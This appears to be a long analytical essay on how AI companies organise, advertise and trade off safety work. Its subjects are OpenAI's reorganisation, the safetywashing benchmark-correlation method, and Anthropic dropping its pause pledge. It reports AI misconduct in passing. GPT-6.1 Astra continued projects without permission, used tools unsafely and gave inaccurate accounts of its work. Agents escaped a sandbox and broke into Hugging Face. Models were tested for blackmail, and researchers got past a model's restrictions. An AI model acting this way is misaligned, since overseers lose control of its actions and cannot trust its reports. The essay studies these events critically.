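The spokesperson did not mention anyone in charge of these. Someone may well be, since a two-sentence reply to a journalist would not list every role. Still, dividing the work by subject suits some dangers better than others. A biologist can be responsible for assessing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. But an agent that escapes from a test environment uses hacking skills, acts for a long time without instructions and gets around safeguards, so a specialist in each of these areas might see only part of the problem.

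### "Everyone's job" at xAI

In February 2026, former xAI staff said that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Musk answered that safety is everyone's job. His answer resembles Chen's argument but does not require a company to have any specialists, whereas Chen kept them and changed whom they reported to.

It also doesn't contradict the former staff, because a company can tell every engineer to be careful and still have no working safety organisation. Airlines tell all their employees to care about safety, but they also employ inspectors who can ground an aircraft. Somebody at xAI has to write the test for whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, run it on each new version and decide what score is too high. If that is nobody's main job, it competes for time with the engineers' main work.

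Written rules could partly make up for a missing team, but METR found that xAI's safety framework had no conditions for halting development. The former staff may have been bitter, and "dead org" is a judgement without figures, so their remark doesn't establish how much testing xAI did. Even so, OpenAI could answer the Financial Times by pointing to particular posts and a reporting line, while Musk's reply gave outsiders nothing similar to check.

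### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that embedded safety staff can have real influence. The model was due to reach ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but the company announced on 28 September that it was holding it back. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which she did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

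The model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful, except when it leads the model to keep going past an obstacle meant to stop it.

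OpenAI delayed the launch on the day before its annual developer conference, less than three months after the merger, when its head of safety reported to a research executive. If embedding had left the safety staff powerless, one would expect such a launch to go ahead. The company had other delays that year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI said in August that its largest planned training run was on hold. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to monitoring. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It said these requirements slow its releases.

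A sceptic might say that safety and product goals coincided for this model, since customers would not want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that failed a safety evaluation for biological weapons.

Outside pressure may also have contributed to the delay. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and during a wider industry push to slow down, which Altman had joined. That timing would have suited a company that wanted to look careful. But OpenAI would not have needed to tell the press that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, so the test results were probably at least a large part of the reason.

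The episode is also better evidence for a strict check at the end than for embedding specialists in research. Chen argued that those specialists would catch problems early. They should catch problems with the balance between persistence and permission during training, yet OpenAI called off the release with only weeks to go. Perhaps the specialists did raise the issue earlier and hoped that more training would fix it. Either way, somebody protected users by being willing to give up a launch date, and a separate team with enough authority could have done the same.

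### Who sees the whole picture, and who can say no

Constantin objected mainly that the Preparedness changes left no single team with a view of all the risks. OpenAI can answer that Jain has that view, since the three research leaders report to her, and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence across all three areas. That is a decent answer on paper, but Jain has many other duties and the advisory group can only recommend. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open how many are.

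Critics of the July merger argued, in The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. A specialist who finds a serious fault takes it to Jain, who takes it to Glaese, who is also responsible for getting research done. Glaese may care a great deal about safety, but must still weigh it against research alone, whereas two executives with different jobs would have had to debate the decision.

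Separate teams have the opposite problem, because what one group knows may never reach another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, unintentionally gave an example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026. He said that early in the year some of the company's best engineers had built a sandbox, a sealed environment for running models, that was as secure as they could make it on cloud infrastructure. Yet in July agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Either the new sandbox was not good enough or it was not protecting that work. Asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to test its defences sooner, Brockman said the company had since put a quarter of its production engineers on security and had teams working "very tightly in a loop". If the better sandbox was not in use, that supports Chen, whose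 merger was at most three weeks old at the time of the break-in.

A reorganisation can also become a cut without anyone deciding to make one. Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, all left in the summer of 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Moving people to new groups preserves their work only if they stay or somebody else learns to do it. One of Axios's sources called the company's wider run of executive departures an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders, so some of the replacements may be better, but four senior people take a lot of knowledge with them when they leave.

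### What would tell a reorganisation from a cut

Headcount, the figure companies most often give, can be misleading. Suppose ten people in a separate team spend all their time testing models for dangerous abilities. The company moves them into product groups and hires five more safety staff. Each of the fifteen now spends a third of the week on those tests and the rest on making the product refuse fewer harmless questions. Headcount has risen by half, while testing has fallen from the equivalent of ten full-time jobs to five.

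A record of what happened to the work would settle far more than a headcount. It would need to cover at least the following.

| What to record before and after the move | Sign of a reorganisation | Sign of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours on the original work hold steady | The same people mostly do product work |
| Projects | Each has a new owner and later produces results | Projects lapse, or nobody can say who runs them |
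| Compute | The old allocation moves with the staff | The chips return to the general budget |
| Power to delay a launch | Staff can appeal to someone who does not own the launch date | Objections stop with the manager who does |

A company could publish most of this without revealing trade secrets, and could give compute as a percentage. For Preparedness, outsiders can already check a small part of it by comparing system cards from before and after July 2026 to see whether any tests in the three tracked areas have disappeared. If none have, the claim that OpenAI abandoned the work is hard to defend. The cards would not show whether the people running the tests had half as much time, or whether anyone was still working on the five areas outside the tracked list.

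## The view that safety claims have become marketing

A company can cut its safety staff, or move them to other teams, and still advertise safety. Customers, investors and legislators want reassurance about powerful products, so looking safe is worth money. Some critics argue that companies therefore favour safety activity that outsiders can see, and neglect work that protects people but is hard to publicise.

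Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI assistants. One supplier has a chart showing that its new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on a safety test. The other spent its money making patient records harder to steal, and can only report that nobody has stolen any. The first supplier may well win the contract, which would encourage its managers to spend more on producing such charts. That supplier has not lied, but its score could have risen simply because the new model is better at everything.

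### How the correlation test works

The word "safetywashing" is older than *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), but the paper gave researchers a way to measure the idea. It tests how closely a model's general ability predicts its score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. If ability predicts the score closely, a company can raise the score by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

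1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because of its units.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
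3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and compute the Spearman correlation with the capability scores. This compares rankings. It is 100% if both tests put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is the calculation for five invented models and only two capability benchmarks. Because the benchmarks are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, so a model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by √2.

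| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.93 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 35 | −0.73 | 55 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.47 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 1.20 | 65 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 1.93 | 75 | 55 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For truthfulness, only models B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For attacks resisted, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −30%. A company that replaced model C with model E could advertise a 25-point rise in truthfulness without mentioning that the new model resists fewer attacks.

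### What the test found

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. These are some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark or measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
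|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
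| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to create ETHICS, a benchmark that did badly in the analysis, so they were not simply promoting their own work.

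A benchmark's name turned out to be a poor guide to what it measures. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One way to measure it is the Brier score, which adds a penalty for uncertainty to a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second model scores about five times better on a "calibration" measure only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

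Ren and colleagues named public relations as one cause of safetywashing, especially when a company is under pressure from the public or regulators. They also blamed researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants, and a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. The correlations cannot show whether the cause was one of these motives or an honest mistake. One of their examples was Google DeepMind, which reported its Gemma models' results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. The questions in that part come with a passage that gives the answer. The test's creators included them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, which probe for bias. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

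### Later tests of the idea

None of the 26 chat models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and eight belonged to a single family, Qwen 1.5, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models from 31 families, including some closed commercial models, on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the earlier result. Rankings on some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more closely with capability than with other benchmarks for the same safety concept.

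One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. When a buyer sees a higher BBQ score, the model may reason better but be just as biased as before.

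But Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test could matter more than its subject. Benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, perhaps because "bias" or "refusal" covers several things. A low correlation with capability therefore doesn't make a benchmark a good measure of safety, as Ren and colleagues had also warned.

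The pattern is less clear for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A company could get a respectable safety score on it with a model that is neither safe nor capable. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models tested.

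They also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −44%), but the correlation weakened to −16% when they tested 40 models. Another correlation fell from 85% with nine models to 16% with 20. The five models in the invented example would be far too few to establish anything about a real benchmark.

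A correlation of rankings also doesn't measure how far a score moves. If the truthfulness scores in the example ran from 50.1 to 50.5 in the same order, the correlation would still be 90%, but the difference would be too small to advertise. Ren and colleagues mention "slope" for this reason. In a comment on the forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), a reader called nostalgebraist objected that the paper's methods section never defines the term.

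### A better model is still better

One reply is that users still benefit from a property that improves with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants a true answer, whether it came from a safety team or a larger training run. A company that reports fewer false answers may be telling its customers what they need to know.

That is right about the product, but it doesn't show that the company did any safety work. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve as models become more capable. They argue that safety researchers should work on problems that capability gains will not fix, and they point out that greater capability also gives models more knowledge useful for weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that evaluators might judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than its much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help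 anyone design a weapon.

A company could answer most of the objection by publishing each safety benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. It could also test the same model before and after safety training, to separate the effect of the training from that of size. They doubt that these practices would last once a benchmark became popular, because raising the score by other means would be too tempting.

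### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Concern for public image can also affect which results a company releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

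Most of this is about products, because a company that gives away a useful method helps its rivals, as Google did with the transformer, the design behind most modern chatbots. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding a poor result protects a reputation more than a trade secret. If a paper on a rival's weaknesses described a security flaw, holding it back could also leave that rival's users exposed for longer.

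According to the summary in *Shifting Tides*, a personal blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind answered that the rules tell researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The complaint was about papers that never appeared, which the number published does not address.

DeepMind still warned publicly about the dangers of AI, though. Within days of the Financial Times story, Fortune (2025) covered a 145-page DeepMind paper on AI safety that raised the possibility of severe harm from AGI. Fortune (2026) noted that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These examples are evidence against a general ban on bad news. But a paper showing that Gemini is now worse than a competitor's model would embarrass Google much more than a warning about the AI that any company might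 build in the future.

### OpenAI's economists

A dispute at OpenAI was more directly about image. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this in December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) adds that at least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred to publish findings like its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

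The team's place in the company makes the complaint more plausible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. A manager in that job has reason to worry about a gloomy paper, although the reporting line does not prove that Lehane blocked one. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, had said when he left that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

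Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but had to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. That could mean helping to solve a problem as well as describing it, or considering the consequences for OpenAI before publishing. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. OpenAI has since brought in part-time economists in residence to lead their own projects. Having more economists is welcome, but it is still unclear whether the company would let one of them publish a bleak forecast.

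Research on jobs is not safety work in the sense of testing or controlling models, but a safety researcher with an unflattering result could face the same pressure. Cunningham now works at METR, which evaluates AI models.

### The timing of the Safety Fellowship

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation into the company's neglected safety promises, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The investigation reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company representative said this was "not, like, a thing". Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew noted.

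The timing is only suggestive. A fellowship with a partner organisation, an application form and fixed dates takes more than a morning to arrange, so OpenAI did not create it in response to the article. OpenAI knew that the reporters were working on the story and could have timed the announcement around it, but it could equally have set the date weeks before.

OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a stipend, computing support and mentors from September 2026 to February 2027, and expected a substantial piece of research from each. It gave them credits for using its models but no access to internal systems, so they can use released models to study many problems but cannot inspect an unreleased one or delay its launch. The programme adds to safety research but does not replace what an internal team that has been shut down could do.

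### Warnings as advertisements

Other critics make the opposite charge, that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his remarks as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing.

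Axios answered that prominent figures had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. That makes it unlikely that Hubinger made up the danger for the listing, but Axios also cited Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both sell AI. The admission that Anthropic has no plan is harder to explain as marketing because, although it might impress someone who wants the most powerful model available, it could put off cautious investors.

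David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. The campaign group ControlAI makes nearly the opposite complaint. Its *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction with Anthropic's lobbying against testing and auditing rules proposed in California. If Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back its rivals, it would more likely have supported those rules. The lobbying fits better with the view that companies would rather talk about danger than accept limits, though a company may also oppose a bill because it thinks the bill is badly designed.

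Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it restricted the full version to trusted partners. The announcement was also a strong advertisement for the model's skill at hacking. The next month, the Trump administration cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable 5, a related public model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, Sherwood News reported. The order reportedly came after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's restrictions and Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with officials, so Anthropic's warnings were not the only cause. But the warnings had helped make officials nervous about such models, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had good reason to avoid that.

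## The view that competition makes one company's restraint too costly

A company's leaders may want to be careful and still take resources away from safety work, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. It then loses the customers and investors whose money pays for chips and researchers. People who explain the shift this way put less weight on greed or vanity. They expect a cautious chief executive to make much the same cuts as a reckless one, so they look for remedies that bind every company at once.

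### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose Alder and Birch are the only companies building advanced AI. Each can work carefully or rush. The scores below cover everything a company cares about, including its profits and the risk of a disaster.

| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| **Alder rushes** | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

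If Birch is careful, Alder scores 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If Birch rushes, Alder scores 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Alder gains a point by rushing whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. So both rush and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that rushes. If Birch is careful, Alder earns 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If Birch rushes, Alder earns 0 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Alder now does better by being careful in both cases, as it would with any penalty above 1 point. But if only Alder faces the penalty, Alder is careful and scores 1, while Birch rushes and scores 4. A company that promises to pause whatever its rivals do is in effect penalising only itself.

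Alder and Birch might both stay careful without a regulator if they face the choice every year and can see what the other did. Suppose that once Alder rushes, Birch rushes every year afterwards. Alder then gains one point in the year it first rushes and loses one in every later year. If Alder values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals or exceeds the one-point gain when *d* is at least one half. Two fairly patient companies could therefore stay careful. They could not if neither could see what the other was doing, or if winning once meant winning for good, as some people expect of the first company to build superintelligence.

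### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a good test of this view because bad motives are a less obvious explanation there. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. In September 2023 it published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not get them ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

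In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

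The difference between what Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it plans to do itself is largest for the most capable models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use it or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results, but a company could do all of that and still be unable to make the argument.

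Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that its own risks are contained, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is when a promise to pause would set Anthropic back the most. The second resembles the deal between Alder and Birch and has the same weakness, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situation applies.

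Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but version 3.4 still had a section on commitments related to competitors.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

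In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also a political climate hostile to regulation and a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time the results were ready. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous result was unlikely to do that.

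Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

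Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes his account of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had found that its models crossed the highest thresholds, it would have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company's judgments had been unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

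This argument is stronger than it may sound. If a test result is ambiguous and one reading would stop the company's main work, the people who interpret it will be tempted to choose the other. A weaker promise could therefore produce more honest reports. But it also gives those reports less effect, because Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous and continue its work.

Karnofsky presented the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. He had been pressing for it since February 2025, and he said the lack of regulation was already well known by the time the change happened. But the main flaw he described arose from competition. He thought that meeting the highest security standards on the expected timetable could require Anthropic to pause for years, and that this would be a mistake because he did not expect the other companies to pause too.

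He also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, because he believed some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, Birch might doubt the danger and score an open race at 3.5 instead of 2. It would then refuse a deal in which both companies were careful and scored 3. A penalty of 2 would lower Birch's score for the race to 1.5, so it would prefer the deal, but a promise from Alder would not change its choice.

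Futurism suspected another motive, pressure from the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic and was reportedly threatening to cut the company off when the new policy appeared. But that dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and dropping the pause did nothing to settle it. Karnofsky's year of lobbying inside the company also makes a sudden concession unlikely.

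Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, treats the abandoned commitments as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that its commitments were binding. An outsider who relied on the pause has reason to feel misled, even if dropping it was the right decision.

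### What replaced the pause

Anthropic added three things in version 3.0:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding.
- A Risk Report every three to six months covers the dangers of all its public models, and of internal ones that pose significant extra risk.
- Outside experts must review a Risk Report when it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

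Anthropic must also publish its reasoning if it relies on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must then approve the report. These requirements make it harder for the company to use the competitive argument without outsiders noticing, but may not otherwise limit its use.

The Roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for getting round its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the efforts of all the outsiders it paid to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific and the company had given itself only moderate odds of success. A target can evidently prompt a company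 to do safety work even when there is no penalty for missing it. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have met this one if it had conflicted with a major launch.

### A prediction from 2024

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and according to Gallagher, who quotes them, they argued that investors and suppliers of compute would not tolerate promises that cut their returns. In their view, even a company that began with safety in mind would have to act like one that wanted only profit, or lose the money it needed to keep up.

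Hermle and Leicht were right about the outcome at Anthropic. "Easily" is doubtful, since the change took Karnofsky about a year. Anthropic also dropped the promise before it had to keep it, because it expected that keeping it would be inconvenient. None of the company's published reasons mentions investors. That is only weak evidence against Hermle and Leicht, because a company would be unlikely to announce that its investors had objected to safety. Still, the outcome supports their forecast more than it supports their explanation.

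### What competition leaves unexplained

Competition explains well why a company would drop a commitment to pause, because a pause stops its most important project while its rivals carry on. It explains much less well why OpenAI refused compute to its Superalignment team. Giving such a small team some extra chips would have slowed the next model slightly, if at all. Handing over the full 20% it had promised would have slowed it more, but OpenAI chose that figure itself when it was already competing with Google and Anthropic.

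The companies also behave differently under the same competitive pressure. xAI's safety framework, for example, did not include conditions for halting development, which METR found in the frameworks of four rivals. If competition alone determined how companies behave, such differences should be smaller.

Anthropic has since provided the best counterexample. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down without help from regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused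 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

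It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost through the delay. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The post still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so part of the work would make commercial sense even without concern for the public.

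Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although a stock index was adding the company that day, so funds that track the index had to buy. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, but the rise is not what one would expect from Hermle and Leicht's explanation.

So a company can restrain itself for six weeks. Competition probably limits how long it can wait, and six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old security standards might take. Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough either, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation to govern the pace of the whole industry.

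Amodei also argues that competition can work in favour of safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this is a reward for care, and a reward of more than 1 point would change Alder's choice just as a penalty would. It should work best for practices that are easy to copy, such as a new safety test, because a rival is unlikely to give up months of progress to win over a recruit.

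Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. If so, Anthropic cannot treat competition as purely external, because it adds to the pressure on OpenAI and Google.

A company may still think it should race if it trusts itself more than its rivals. Another of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this with odds of about 80% that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if someone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. But if a rival likewise trusts itself more than Anthropic, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong about which is safer.

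### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

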